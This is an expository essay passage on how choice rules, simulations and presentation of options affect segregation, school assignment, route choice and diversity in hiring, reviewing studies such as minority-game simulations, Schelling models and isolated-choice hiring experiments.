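Changes of priorities that have nothing to do with diversity, such as replacing test scores with a lottery or a lottery with distance, also shrink somebody's menu. Abolishing the reserve would do the same, taking S off b1's menu whenever a1 and a2 both wanted it. Anyone who objects to a reserve only because it takes away an option therefore has the same objection to every other change of priorities, including repealing the reserve.

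The theorem does not apply if the starting point is inefficient. Suppose every child has to attend the school in their zone, so that each menu contains one school. The city could instead give children first priority at their zone school and run top trading cycles. Every child could keep their old school, so no menu would shrink, and some could exchange it for one they like better. If enough families wanted to cross zone lines in the right directions, the schools would become more mixed. The theorem also does not apply to a city whose present mechanism rewards misreporting, as Boston's did.

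Good design also cannot make everyone free at the same time. Basteck and Lojkine study the assignment of *n* objects to *n* people under efficient rules that even groups cannot manipulate. Under any such rule, there are cases in which one person can have any object and another has no choice at all. With four or more people, no such rule can both give each person a free choice of all the objects in at least one case and limit each person's power over any other to the minimum that efficiency requires. Top trading cycles gives each person that free choice, but in some cases it also lets one person determine which of the *n* objects another receives by changing only their own preference list.

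### When classmates matter

All these results about schools assume that students care only about their own place. In the worked example, a1 has both S and T on the menu under every rule, but a1's classmate at S is a2 without the reserve and b1 with it. The reserve therefore makes a1 better off if a1 wants a mixed class and worse off if a1 wants to stay with a2.

Menus can in principle include classmates, with items such as "S with a2" and "S with b1" instead of S and T. But a1's menu would contain "S with a2" without the reserve and "S with b1" under the reserve, so neither menu would contain the other. By Basteck and Lojkine's definition, neither rule would then give a1 more freedom than the other.

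Honest reporting also becomes harder to guarantee. Suppose a2 prefers S to T unless b1 is at T. The best list for a2 then depends on where b1 ends up, which a2 cannot know when filling in the form. No single list of schools is best for a2 whatever the others report, so deferred acceptance is no longer strategy-proof for a2.

A longer form that asked about classmates would not solve the problem in general. If people may rank complete assignments in any order, every strategy-proof rule with three or more possible results lets one person dictate the result, according to a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. A city could avoid this only if it knew that families' preferences about classmates were limited in some helpful way.

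The residents in the equilibrium models were at the other extreme. They cared only about who lived around them, and a charge could make them take account of their effect on their neighbours. Families choosing a school probably care about both the school and the classmates. A list that puts S first does not show whether the family wants the teachers at S or the other children there, and a reserve changes only which children are there.

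## Simulations that vary the decision rule and keep preferences fixed

A simulation avoids the difficulty of inferring motives from a list of schools, because the programmer sets every agent's preferences. The programmer can then keep those preferences fixed, change only the decision rule, and see whether the aggregate pattern changes. If it does, the preferences cannot be inferred from the pattern, which casts doubt on step 1 of the override argument.

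### One goal, three rules

The minority game suits this test because all its players want the same thing, which is to choose the less popular of two options. In each round, only those who do so get a point, and everyone then learns which option won. If the options are two roads, for example, a road fills up when every driver expects it to be empty.

Nallur, O'Toole and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithm Diversity*, used the game to study fairness over time. Most drivers lose on any given morning, but the wins could even out over many mornings. The researchers programmed 501 agents with one of three rules, or with a mix of them.

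In best play, the decision rule Challet and Zhang published with the game in 1997, each agent follows whichever of its few randomly drawn strategies has the highest score. A strategy is a table with one choice for each possible history of the last *m* rounds, so with *m* = 3 there are 2³ = 8 histories and 2⁸ = 256 strategies. A strategy scores a virtual point whenever it would have picked the winning side, whether or not the agent used it.

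The evolutionary rule uses the same strategies but adds copying. At regular intervals of 20 to 100 rounds, each of the ten agents with the lowest scores replaces its strategies with a combination taken from two of the ten best agents, plus a few random changes.

Agents that use Roth-Erev learning pay no attention to the sequence of past winners. Each has a propensity *q* for each road and picks a road with a probability equal to that road's share of the two propensities. After each round it updates both:

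chosen road: new *q* = (1 − *φ*)*q* + *r*(1 − *ε*)

other road: new *q* = (1 − *φ*)*q* + *rε*

Here *r* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *φ* sets how fast the agent forgets, and *ε* sets how much it keeps experimenting. If *φ* = 0.1, *ε* = 0.2 and both propensities start at 1, an agent that picks road A and wins ends up with propensities of 1.7 for A and 1.1 for B, so it picks A next time with a probability of 61 per cent. If it had lost, both propensities would have dropped to 0.9 and it would still be equally likely to pick either road.

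Every game ran for 2,000 rounds, and Nallur and colleagues averaged 100 runs of each set-up. At most 250 of the 501 agents can win a round, so an equal share of the points could never exceed

2,000 × 250/501 ≈ 998.

They measured diversity with the Shannon index, which ecologists use for species:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents that belong to type *i*. Agents with the same rule but different settings, such as different values of *φ*, count as different types. The index is 0 if all the agents are identical and about 6.2 if all 501 differ.

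| Rules in the population | Shannon index | Lowest payoff | Median payoff | Highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best play | 0 | 368 | 483 | 1001 |
| Evolutionary | 0 | 460 | 680 | 1003 |
| Roth-Erev | 0 | 666 | 929 | 1035 |
| Evolutionary and best play | 0.86 | 263 | 509 | 1001 |
| Evolutionary and best play | 2.60 | 340 | 733 | 1002 |
| Roth-Erev and best play | 1.09 | 371 | 499 | 1030 |
| Roth-Erev and best play | 5.03 | 362 | 939 | 1112 |
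| Evolutionary and Roth-Erev | 2.97 | 734 | 883 | 1004 |
| Evolutionary and Roth-Erev | 5.13 | 774 | 957 | 1046 |
| All three | 1.36 | 260 | 526 | 1053 |
| All three | 3.51 | 297 | 905 | 1048 |

All these agents had the same preferences, yet the median payoff was almost twice as high in some populations as in others. The best-play agents were all trying to avoid each other but crowded onto the same road round after round, so an observer might wrongly conclude that they preferred crowded roads.

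### Diversity or a better rule?

Nallur and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that greater diversity spreads the points more fairly. Their best evidence comes from the most diverse mix, which combined evolutionary and Roth-Erev agents. Compared with Roth-Erev agents alone, this mix raised the lowest payoff from 666 to 774 and the median from 929 to 957, while the highest payoff hardly changed.

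The mix of Roth-Erev and best-play agents was almost as diverse, with an index of 5.03, but its lowest payoff was only 362 points, slightly worse than in a population of best-play agents with no diversity. Every population that included best play had a lowest payoff of 371 points or fewer. More diversity also did not narrow the range of payoffs in the successful pairing. The gap between the lowest and highest payoffs was 270 points at an index of 2.97 and 272 at 5.13.

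The index also partly reflects the share of agents using each rule. Best-play agents differ only in how many strategies they hold, so they add few types. Even if every Roth-Erev agent had different settings, a half-and-half mix with best play would score only about 4. The mix that scored 5.03 must therefore have been mostly Roth-Erev agents, and the one that scored 1.09 was presumably mostly best play. The difference between their medians, 939 and 499, may come more from one rule being better than from variety.

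Nallur and colleagues did not test the simplest rule, which is to toss a coin. In a population of coin-tossers, an agent wins whenever at most 249 of the other 500 choose its side. This happens with a probability of about 48.2 per cent, so each agent can expect roughly 964 points over 2,000 rounds. By luck, the worst-off agent would typically score near 900 and the best-off near 1,030. This population has no diversity by the Shannon index, yet its typical and worst-off agents would do better than those in any row of the table. The drivers spread out because their choices are not correlated, and a variety of methods is only one way to achieve this.

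### Agents that adjust themselves

In those mixes, a designer decided which agent got which rule. Nallur and Clarke (2017), in *Clonal Plasticity*, tried to do without the designer's allocation. They took the name from plants that reproduce by cloning, whose genetically identical offspring grow differently in different surroundings. Their agents start out alike and go through the following steps:

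1. Each agent identifies the settings it can alter, such as the length of its memory in best play or *φ* and *ε* in Roth-Erev learning.
2. After a fixed number of rounds, it counts its wins.
3. If it won more than half the rounds, and more than in the previous period, it keeps its settings.
4. If it won more than half but did not improve on the previous period, it alters one setting in the same direction as last time.
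5. If it won less than half, it makes a bigger change.

Anyone repeating the work would have to settle some details. In one passage the bigger change means picking a different setting and moving it in a random direction, and in another it means restoring all the settings to their earlier values. The pseudocode also swaps the conditions for steps 4 and 5.

The procedure produces variety. The 501 evolutionary agents ended up with 501 different settings, and the Roth-Erev agents with 486. Best play, which offered less room for change, produced 60. Nallur and Clarke give the highest Shannon index as 2.7 and conclude that a human designer can create more diversity. But 2.7 is the base-10 logarithm of 501, and the formula they print uses the natural logarithm, which gives 6.2. On the same scale as the earlier results, the agents that adjusted themselves were at least as varied as any population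 the designers had mixed by hand.

Median rewards rose with diversity, from 509 at the bottom of the range to 867 at the top. Rewards also depended heavily on the decision rule. Roth-Erev agents on their own earned between 931 and 953, depending on how often they reviewed their settings. Evolutionary agents were just as diverse, but earned 849 when they reviewed their settings every 20 rounds and only 504 when they did so every 100.

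The fairness results are harder to use. Nallur and Clarke measured fairness with the Gini index, which is zero when everyone earns the same and rises with inequality. The index cannot be negative if no reward is negative, but their full table lists −7.3 and −5.5 for two sets of evolutionary agents. Another row lists a Gini of 25.1 for best play, with an average reward of 496 and a standard deviation below 3. If the Gini is a percentage, two agents picked at random would differ by about 250 points on average, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation if both figures describe the spread between agents. The article's main fairness result, a Gini of 0.9 for the mix of all three rules, is therefore weak evidence.

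### Nobody minds losing a rule

A rota would share the quiet road more evenly than any of these schemes, for example by giving it to one group of 250 today and another 250 tomorrow. Nallur and Clarke point out that somebody would have to record past winners and bar them from winning again, which would end the agents' autonomy. When a designer changes the decision rule instead, each agent can still take either road at any time. Each agent wants only points and usually gets more of them under a better rule, so step 3 of the override argument seems to fail completely.

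It fails so easily because the programmers wrote agents with no wish to keep their rules, so assigning them new ones overrides no preference. People sometimes do care how they choose. A driver may take the old road because she is proud of knowing it. A father who asks his friends about schools may trust them more than any table of results, and may think that choosing a school is something one does with friends. For them the way of choosing is part of what they want, so replacing it could override a preference even if it got them a quicker journey or a better school.

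A person who finished with 362 points in a population where the median was 939 might well also ask who assigned the rules. Clonal plasticity partly answers this complaint, because each agent changes its own settings in response to its own wins. But the designer still installed the procedure for changing them, and no agent can decline it the way a driver can decline to use a route planner.

### Sharp and smooth preferences for neighbours

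In housing models, what people want is easier to confuse with how they choose. Schelling's agents consider all neighbourhoods above a cut-off equally good, whether 51 or 95 per cent of the residents belong to their own group. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, Bruch and Mare (2006) asked whether segregation depends on this sharp cut-off.

They built a grid of 250,000 homes, 15 per cent of them vacant, with equal numbers of black and white agents. At each of a million steps, the program picks one agent, which compares its present home with every vacancy. It chooses home *j* with probability

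exp(*βF*(*x*ⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(*βF*(*x*ₖ)),

where *x*ⱼ is its own group's share of the 24 homes around *j*, and *F* turns that share into a measure of how attractive the home is. The number *β* sets how far attraction outweighs chance. At *β* = 0 the agent moves at random, and at very high values it nearly always picks the most attractive home.

Bruch and Mare tried several shapes for *F*, including a single jump at one-half, a staircase of ten small steps and a straight line. They started from an even mix and measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, which runs from 0 to 1. The single jump led to high segregation and the staircase to an intermediate level. With the straight line, the index levelled off at about 0.1. They concluded that preferences alone produce high segregation only if people have thresholds, and that Schelling's result might not carry over to people who notice small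 differences.

Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2007) could not reproduce this in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*. To rule out a mistake of their own, they had different programmers write the model twice, in different languages. In both versions, the straight line produced a mixed city only when chance played a very large part. Bruch and Mare had published their curve for *β* = 1. At that value, an agent with equal numbers of vacancies above and below its threshold moves below it 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under pure chance. At *β* = 55, agents with the straight line were more segregated after a million steps than agents with Schelling's original rule.

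A city with just two neighbourhoods shows why *β* matters so much. Let *m* be one group's share of the first neighbourhood, with the other group in the mirror-image position. With the straight line, the share after the next round of moves is

exp(*βm*) / [exp(*βm*) + exp(*β*(1 − *m*))].

Near an even mix, this formula multiplies any small surplus by about *β*/2, so the surplus shrinks when *β* is below 2 and grows when it is above 2. If the two groups start completely separated and *β* = 1, the share falls from 100 per cent to 73, then 61, then 56, and approaches 50. At *β* = 3 it falls only to 93 per cent and stays there.

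Mare eventually acknowledged the error to van de Rijt and his co-authors. In their published reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) explained that they had found a fault in their code while preparing it for release. They accepted that smooth preferences can produce segregation, and that the curves they had fitted to survey answers from Detroit are consistent with high segregation. They still maintained that the shape of *F* matters. When chance is strong, a few stray moves into the other group's area make it slightly more attractive to the next mover if *F* is a straight line, but change nothing if *F* is a threshold. When chance is weak, they argue, the straight line produces segregation faster than the threshold, though not more of it, because an agent in a 60 per cent neighbourhood is still drawn to an 80 per cent one.

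The override argument requires separating the two parts of the formula. *F* describes what an agent wants, so replacing a threshold with a straight line changes its preferences. Changing *β* alters only how reliably the agent acts on those preferences. In the figures that van de Rijt and colleagues report, raising *β* from 1 to 55 adds 0.53 to the dissimilarity index with the straight line and 0.25 with the threshold. Switching between the two shapes at either value of *β* changes the index by only 0.11 to 0.17.

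How people choose therefore matters here too. But with these preferences, the low-*β* city is mixed because its residents keep ending up in homes they would rather not have. An official who produced a mix by, for example, muddling the information about neighbourhoods would defeat people's preferences, as stated in step 3.

Another of their experiments supports the opposite conclusion. Agents had a peaked preference, valuing an even mix most and a neighbourhood entirely of their own group a quarter as much. When *β* was high, agents who responded to every small difference separated. Agents who were equally content with anything from one-quarter to three-quarters of their own group stayed mixed.

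That band of contentment could be a preference, or equally a rule of thumb that saves people the effort of distinguishing 45 per cent from 55. If it is a rule of thumb, a population that prefers an even mix gets closer to it by settling for "good enough" than by always picking the best home available. Bruch and Mare reply that this contrast depends on a narrow set of assumptions, and that the preferences of black respondents in Detroit are consistent with very low segregation. Van de Rijt and colleagues themselves found that the contrast disappears as the value of an all-own-group neighbourhood approaches zero.

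### Fifty-four ways to look for a home

Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, kept Schelling's threshold preference and varied the way dissatisfied agents choose a new home. An agent might try the nearest vacancies first or search the whole grid at random. It might accept any vacancy, only an improvement, or only a home that meets its threshold. These and a few other variations gave 54 sets of rules, which they ran at different thresholds and densities.

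In 14 of the 54, the city went from mixed to segregated as the threshold rose. In another 20 it did the same but became mixed again at high thresholds, and in 10 it stayed mixed throughout. In the other 10, the pattern depended on how far the agents searched.

The search rule also changed the threshold at which segregation began. When agents judged a neighbourhood by the homes within a radius of ten and there were plenty of vacancies, segregation began at a threshold of about 0.35 if they searched at random and about 0.45 if they searched nearby first. So if everyone wants at least 40 per cent of their neighbours to be like them, the city segregates under random search but stays mixed when people search nearby first. Short moves disturb only the surrounding neighbourhoods, while long moves spread the disturbance across the whole grid. Showing people more homes therefore does not always help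 a mix, although the residents of Beverly hoped it would in their neighbourhood.

The mixed cities at high thresholds show that a mixed street is no better evidence of what people want than a divided one. Suppose every agent wants at least 80 per cent of its neighbours to be of its own group. If agents accept any vacancy, they move constantly and never settle. If they accept only homes that meet the threshold, they stay where they are, because a random starting pattern contains almost no such homes. In both cases the city looks integrated, but almost none of its agents are satisfied.

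Boke and colleagues found that agents who would accept any improvement escaped this trap, and their city became segregated. That rule requires agents to rank one unsatisfactory home above another, which they cannot do under Schelling's threshold, so it slightly changes their preferences as well as how they search.

### Tolerant parents and the journey to school

Simulations of school choice can approach the question from the opposite side, by holding the decision rule fixed and changing what some of the parents want. One such model has 5,760 households in two equal groups and 30 schools with a maximum of 403 pupils each. Parents choose by the same formula as Bruch and Mare's agents, with *β* = 12, so chance plays a small part. They value a school at

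*V*^*α* × *D*^(1 − *α*),

where *V* is their satisfaction with its mix of pupils and *D* is higher the closer it is to home. At *α* = 0 only distance matters, and at *α* = 1 only the mix.

Intolerant parents in this model like a school best when 80 per cent of the pupils belong to their own group. Tolerant parents like an even mix best, but still prefer their child to be in a large majority rather than a small minority. When all parents were intolerant and *α* was 0.3 or more, schools became highly segregated almost regardless of who lived where.

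Making half the parents tolerant reduced school segregation most in a city with mixed neighbourhoods and a moderate concern for distance. At *α* = 0.3, the dissimilarity index for schools was 0.58 after 1,400 rounds, compared with 0.98 without tolerant parents. When distance did not matter, the index reached 0.86 despite the tolerant parents. Mixed schools formed and lasted for a while in that case, until a few chance departures left one group short in a school. Tolerant parents in that group then began to leave as well, and the school tipped. A preference for a short journey, though unrelated to classmates, kept parents in place when small changes in the mix might otherwise have moved them.

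Tolerant parents who had no preference for being in the majority offset the choices of intolerant parents, even where neighbourhoods were highly segregated. Removing the limit on school size also helped in such a city. With the limit in place, the few mixed schools near the boundaries between groups filled up, and tolerant parents who could not get in went back to schools dominated by their own group. Adding places at a full mixed school gives those parents another option without removing any from other parents.

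## Laboratory experiments on how people choose

People may follow rules that nobody thought to program into simulated agents. Experimenters can look for such rules by giving people a goal, such as earning points or money, and watching how they pursue it. They can also let people set their own goals and change only how the choice is presented.

### A segregation game in the classroom

Tsvetkova, Nilsson and colleagues (2015), in *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms*, tested Schelling-type models in 20 Swedish high-school classes. The 399 students were aged 16 to 19, in classes of 13 to 25. Each student used a tablet to move a yellow or blue counter around a six-by-six board shown on a screen at the front of the room. A counter could move up, down, left or right to the next empty square. Its score, from 5 to 100, depended on the share of its own colour among the counters on the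 eight squares around it. Each game ended when everyone had stopped moving, or after two minutes, and only the final score counted. There was no prize money, but the students knew that their total scores would appear on the screen, and nobody mentioned segregation to them until afterwards.

Each class played four games in random order. The researchers also simulated each game with agents that moved only if a move would raise their score.

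| Game | What scored well | Simulated agents | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | At least half of one's neighbours of one's own colour | Strong separation | Slightly stronger separation, with two distinct groups in 17 of 20 classes |
| Diverse | An even mix, with a majority of either colour equally bad | Little separation | Little separation |
| Same and Diverse | An even mix, but with a majority of one's own colour better than a majority of the other | Almost as much separation as in Same | A good mix in most classes |
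| Same or Different | Neighbours of one's own colour, or neighbours of the other | Less separation than among the students | More separation and lower scores |

The Same and Diverse game tests the prediction from equilibrium models that people will separate even if they most prefer an even mix. In the simulation, a few agents quickly formed a frontier between the colours, where the mix was ideal. With no ideal squares left, the others settled behind the frontier on their own side. They scored less there than at the frontier but more than they would have among the other colour, so they stayed.

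The students moved whenever their score was less than perfect, and they seemed to pick a direction at random, without checking whether the new square was better. The Same game was the only one in which most of their moves raised their scores. Students deep in their own colour's territory kept leaving it, so the single-colour areas never became fixed. When Tsvetkova and colleagues reprogrammed the agents to leave any imperfect square in a random direction, the simulation came much closer to the students' results.

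The prediction therefore requires people to stay put when they cannot find anything better, as well as to prefer an even mix and dislike being outnumbered. The scoring gave the students these preferences, but they did not behave as the models assume. Pancs and Vriend had warned that teaching people to prefer integration might do harm, because they would still separate and would like it less. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that the models should not be used to argue against such teaching.

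The same restlessness hurt the students in the Same or Different game. One simple solution was for each colour to gather in its own area, and students shouted suggestions such as "all the yellows up to the top". Four classes tried this, but a few contrarians spoiled it each time. Three classes managed or nearly managed a checkerboard, and the rest found no arrangement that suited everyone.

Moving was also free, and the classes averaged 3.8 moves a second. Families cannot move that often, and one that finds its street merely tolerable may well stay put, as the simulated agents did. The experiment shows that these preferences alone do not necessarily lead to separation. It does not show how often separation would happen where moves are rare and expensive, and Tsvetkova and colleagues urge caution about applying their results to cities.

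### Eighteen drivers and two roads

Drivers choose again every morning, so they have time to form habits. Reinhard Selten, a German economist who shared a Nobel prize for work on game theory, studied this with Thorsten Chmura and other colleagues in *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007). Groups of 18 people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. If *M* of them took the main road and *S* took the side road, the travel times were

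main road: 6 + 2*M*

side road: 12 + 3*S*

and shorter journeys earned more money. With 12 drivers on the main road and 6 on the side road, both journeys take 30 units of time. A driver who switched alone would take 33 on the side road or 32 on the main road, so this split is an equilibrium. It is also almost the best split for the group. The 18 journeys take 540 units in total, and the best possible division, 11 and 7, would save just one unit. The harder problem is who should go where, since there are 18,564 ways to choose six drivers for the side road.

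In six sessions the drivers learned only how long their own road had taken, and in another six they learned the times for both roads. In both cases, the average number of drivers on each road was very close to the equilibrium, but the numbers fluctuated from round to round until the end. Drivers who switched roads often tended to earn less. Seeing both times led drivers to switch less and made the fluctuations smaller, while everyone could still choose either road.

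The drivers did not all respond to experience in the same way. Some tended to switch after a slow journey, which Selten and his colleagues called a direct response. Others had the contrary habit of switching after a fast journey, perhaps because they expected the fast road to attract a crowd. A statistic called Yule's *Q* measures the difference. Suppose a driver switches *a* times and stays *b* times after slow journeys, and switches *c* times and stays *d* times after fast ones. Then

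*Q* = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*),

which runs from 1 for a purely direct response to −1 for a purely contrary one. A driver who switches after 30 of 50 slow journeys and 10 of 50 fast ones scores about 0.71.

Nobody assigned these habits, whereas in the simulated minority games a designer assigned each agent its rule. Drivers with the contrary habit help offset the mass switching that caused crowding in those games. But the experiment had no comparison group made up entirely of direct responders, so we cannot determine how much the mix of habits contributed. Independent choices with the right odds, like those of the coin-tossers, would also produce averages near 12 and 6.

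### Filling one post or five

The students and drivers pursued goals an experimenter had set, but a manager filling a job has to decide what matters, and how the task is organised can affect that decision. *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020) reports six preregistered experiments that tested this with 3,509 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour marketplace.

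In the first experiment, participants imagined hiring for a technology company with five vacancies. Some filled all five, and others filled only one. Each vacancy had three candidates, who were the same in both conditions. At least two were men, and any woman had a middling amount of experience. The other experiments used similar tasks, some with real consequences.

| Task | Participants | Women chosen by people picking one person | Women chosen by people picking several |
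|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined technology hires | 500 | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Authors for a school English course | 598 | 24.0% | 29.5% |
| Technology hires, with a question about diversity afterwards | 502 | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Technology hires, no statement from the company | 1,038, shared with the next row | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| Technology hires, after reading that the company values diversity | (as above) | 36.5% | 37.1% |
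| Leader of a real team in a business competition | 271 | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Speakers for a real academic conference | 600 | 32.2% | 45.8% |

The effect is in the same direction throughout, but its size varies a great deal, and the results for the authors and for the 502-person experiment are close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The conference figures also have a small unexplained discrepancy. The percentages differ by 13.6 points, but the regression gives 16.3, even though it has no other predictors.

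It is also not obvious which column shows bias. The candidates for leader of the competition team were one woman and two men with comparable backgrounds, so a random pick would choose the woman a third of the time. People who picked only the leader chose her less often than that, and people who picked the whole team chose her more often. The candidates for the other two posts were all men, so choosing her was the only way to get a mixed team. For the conference, people who picked a single speaker chose a woman about as often as a random draw would have.

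Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to attention. One person cannot be diverse, so people who pick one person at a time may not think about diversity. Participants rated how much they had considered the team's diversity on a seven-point scale. Those who filled one post averaged 3.32, and those who filled all five averaged 4.03. When participants read that the company strongly valued diversity, the gap between the two conditions disappeared. However, they also learned what their employer wanted from that statement, so it did more than direct their attention. In a supplementary experiment that swapped the candidates' genders, people who filled one post chose fewer men, so the effect seems to concern the mix and not women in particular.

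Later work supports the result for gender but not for age. *Too Old to Be a Diversity Hire* (Jolles, Juanchich and Piccoli, 2023) reports five experiments with 4,096 people in the United Kingdom, using older men in place of the women. In the first, people who filled several posts chose an older candidate 11.8 per cent of the time, compared with 6.6 per cent for people who filled one (the article's discussion gives the lower figure as 8.8). The effect did not appear in three further experiments, and the pooled data show no reliable difference. When an older and a younger candidate had equal experience, participants picked the younger one about twice as often as the older one, however many posts they were filling.

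The fifth experiment also included female candidates, whom people chose 69 per cent of the time when filling several posts and 57 per cent when filling one. This gap remained even when the company had announced that it wanted more women, older people and non-white staff, contrary to what Chang and colleagues found. The announcement raised the selection of older candidates from 17 to 35 per cent. Choosing several people at once may therefore help only a group that people are already fairly willing to hire, while getting them to hire from a less favoured group took an explicit statement from the company.

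*The isolated choice effect* (Luo, Zhou and Song, 2022) extended the work to race in eight experiments. The article gives the sample size as both 2,792 and 2,972. Participants who hired several people together were more likely to choose black candidates than participants who hired one at a time. The researchers also expected people who fired several employees together to be more likely to include black employees, and they report that their predictions largely held. People who wanted a diverse workforce would not diversify the list of people to dismiss, so the pattern looks more like a habit of picking some of each from any list.

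### Lists sorted into groups

Psychologists had already found that habit in other settings. PCI Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) illustrates diversification bias with a buffet, where people take fairly even amounts of everything even if they like some dishes much more than others. In a related effect, partition dependence, people's choices vary with how the options are grouped. Someone who thinks of the buffet as hot and cold food will fill a different plate from someone who thinks of it as meat and fish.

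Feng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Let's choose one of each*, applied this to job candidates. When they sorted a list of candidates by gender, nationality or university, people chose a group that was more varied in that attribute. The chosen candidates were no less competent on average. Telling people that the candidates belonged to different categories, without sorting the list, did not have this effect. In D Magazine (2020), the researchers describe the thought behind these choices as "Let's choose some from each category."

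One of the experiments used experienced professionals. According to HR Dive's *Resume 'partitioning' can counter implicit bias in hiring, study says* (2020), 121 human resources managers each picked four of 16 applicants. With an unsorted list, 14 per cent of the managers chose someone from each of the four universities. With a list sorted by university, 35 per cent did. If each university supplied four of the applicants, a manager who took no notice of universities would cover all four with a probability of

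4⁴ / 1,820 ≈ 14 per cent,

where 1,820 is the number of ways to pick four people out of 16. On that assumption, the managers with the unsorted list were not avoiding a mix of universities. They chose as though universities made no difference, and the headings gave them a reason to spread their choices.

Headings can also hurt the candidates grouped under them. Feng and colleagues found that participants choosing only one candidate were more likely to pick someone who was not grouped with others. A list that put all the women under one heading and gave each man his own would presumably hurt the women's chances. Sorting had a stronger effect on people with weaker stereotypes about the group, much as choosing several people together helped women but not older men.

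The wider evidence on partition dependence is good but uneven. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found it in decisions about money and consumption, with weaker effects among people who had more relevant experience or stronger preferences. In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) could not reliably reproduce one of those experiments, though they did not dispute the general effect. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) reran classic experiments on how categories influence people's estimates of probability. Most of the results held up among 603 Americans, but with smaller effects. Estimating a probability is a different task from choosing a colleague, so these results support sorted lists in hiring only indirectly.

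The way a vacancy is framed can also affect who is chosen, even if nobody designed the framing. In *Demographic “Stickiness”*, Chang and Kirgios found that people choosing a replacement for a departing group member are disproportionately likely to pick someone of the same demographic identity. Their evidence comes from four experiments with 2,900 people and from records of American judges and company directors. They suggest this is partly because people want to avoid changing the group's make-up. Describing a post as "Maria's old job" may therefore lead to a different appointment than simply advertising it, although neither restricts the choice.

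### Which choice shows the preference?

Suppose a manager would appoint one woman when filling five posts separately but two when filling them together. The hiring experiments assigned each person to only one arrangement, so they didn't observe anyone choosing both ways. But because the assignment was random, differences this large mean that some people would have chosen differently under the other arrangement. The manager's choice when she sees the whole team may seem to be her real preference, which the separate decisions hid from her.

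In some cases that is clearly right. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, reran seven classic experiments on separate and combined decisions with 896 Americans, and found support for six. One of them, which goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, asks people to make two choices:

1. a certain gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000
2. a certain loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

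Many people choose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better at the same odds. People choose better when they see the combined results. Anyone who wants more money makes a mistake by choosing the worse pair, and can recognise it once someone combines the results for them.

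People often make the mistake of treating linked choices separately. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) found that this best described 74 per cent of participants in experiments on investment, sharing and shopping. Only 13 per cent were best described as considering the choices all together.

Hiring has no equivalent of the extra $10, so no calculation can show which team the manager should have wanted. Seeing the whole set can also mislead people. The Behavioral Scientist's *Choice bracketing* describes experiments in which people chose snacks for three occasions. Those who chose all three in advance picked more variety than those who chose one each time, but some who chose in advance later wanted less variety. Wong and Feldman did not rerun these experiments. If the results are right, the combined choice was further from what those people wanted when it was time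 to eat.

Dolan (2025), in *Diversity initiatives trigger pro-White hiring bias in conservatives, study reveals*, reports research in which recruitment materials that highlighted diversity led conservatives to favour white candidates and liberals to favour black ones. Because the same prompt moved people in opposite directions, an official cannot assume that drawing attention to diversity simply removes bias and reveals people's true preferences.

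### Nudges and the inner rational agent

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offer a different defence of changing how options are presented. In *Nudge* (2008), they imagine the director of a school cafeteria who finds that children eat more of whatever is at eye level. She could arrange the food at random, to maximise profit, or to make the children better off, but she has to put something at eye level. An employer also has to list candidates in some order, whether by name, date or group. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the person who arranges the options should try to make choosers better off, as judged by the choosers themselves, while leaving every option open and easy to choose.

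The premise is hard to dispute, but even if every list has an order, an employer can still choose between an order meant to produce a certain result and one picked without regard to the result. The inevitability argument therefore answers objections to influence as such, but not objections to deliberate steering. *Nudge* answers the latter by appealing to the standard of people's own judgement.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised that standard in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that behavioural economists try to work out what makes people better off in their own judgement by reconstructing what they would choose with full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. This approach treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts their choices, and assumes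 that removing the distortions would reveal the agent's consistent preferences.

Infante and his co-authors doubted that such preferences always exist. They imagined a man called Joe, who picks cake if it is at the front of the counter and fruit if it is not. They then imagined SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but knows everything relevant and never makes an error of logic. SuperReasoner might still want cake more when it is at the front, because wanting something more when it is in view is not a mistake in reasoning. Perfect reasoning would therefore not tell us whether Joe "really" prefers cake or fruit.

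The hiring experiments fit this criticism fairly well. For the school course, Chang and colleagues asked all participants to rank 25 authors in their heads. Some then reported their top five, and others reported one author from a randomly assigned place in their top five. If participants had stable rankings and reported them accurately, both groups should have named the same share of women on average, but women made up 29.5 per cent of the first group's choices and 24.0 per cent of the second's. The difference is only just significant, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Fox and colleagues also found that grouping has less effect on people with strong preferences, which suggests that presentation has the most influence on people who have little preference for it to distort.

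Sunstein later accepted part of this point. In a 2018 reply to Sugden, he distinguished people who already know what they want and are helped by a nudge to get it from people who have no clear preference beforehand. Someone with no clear preference might be content with the result of either presentation, and then their own judgement does not settle which is better. That would require a direct argument about their welfare. For a shortlist, the argument would have to include the candidates' interests as well as the manager's.

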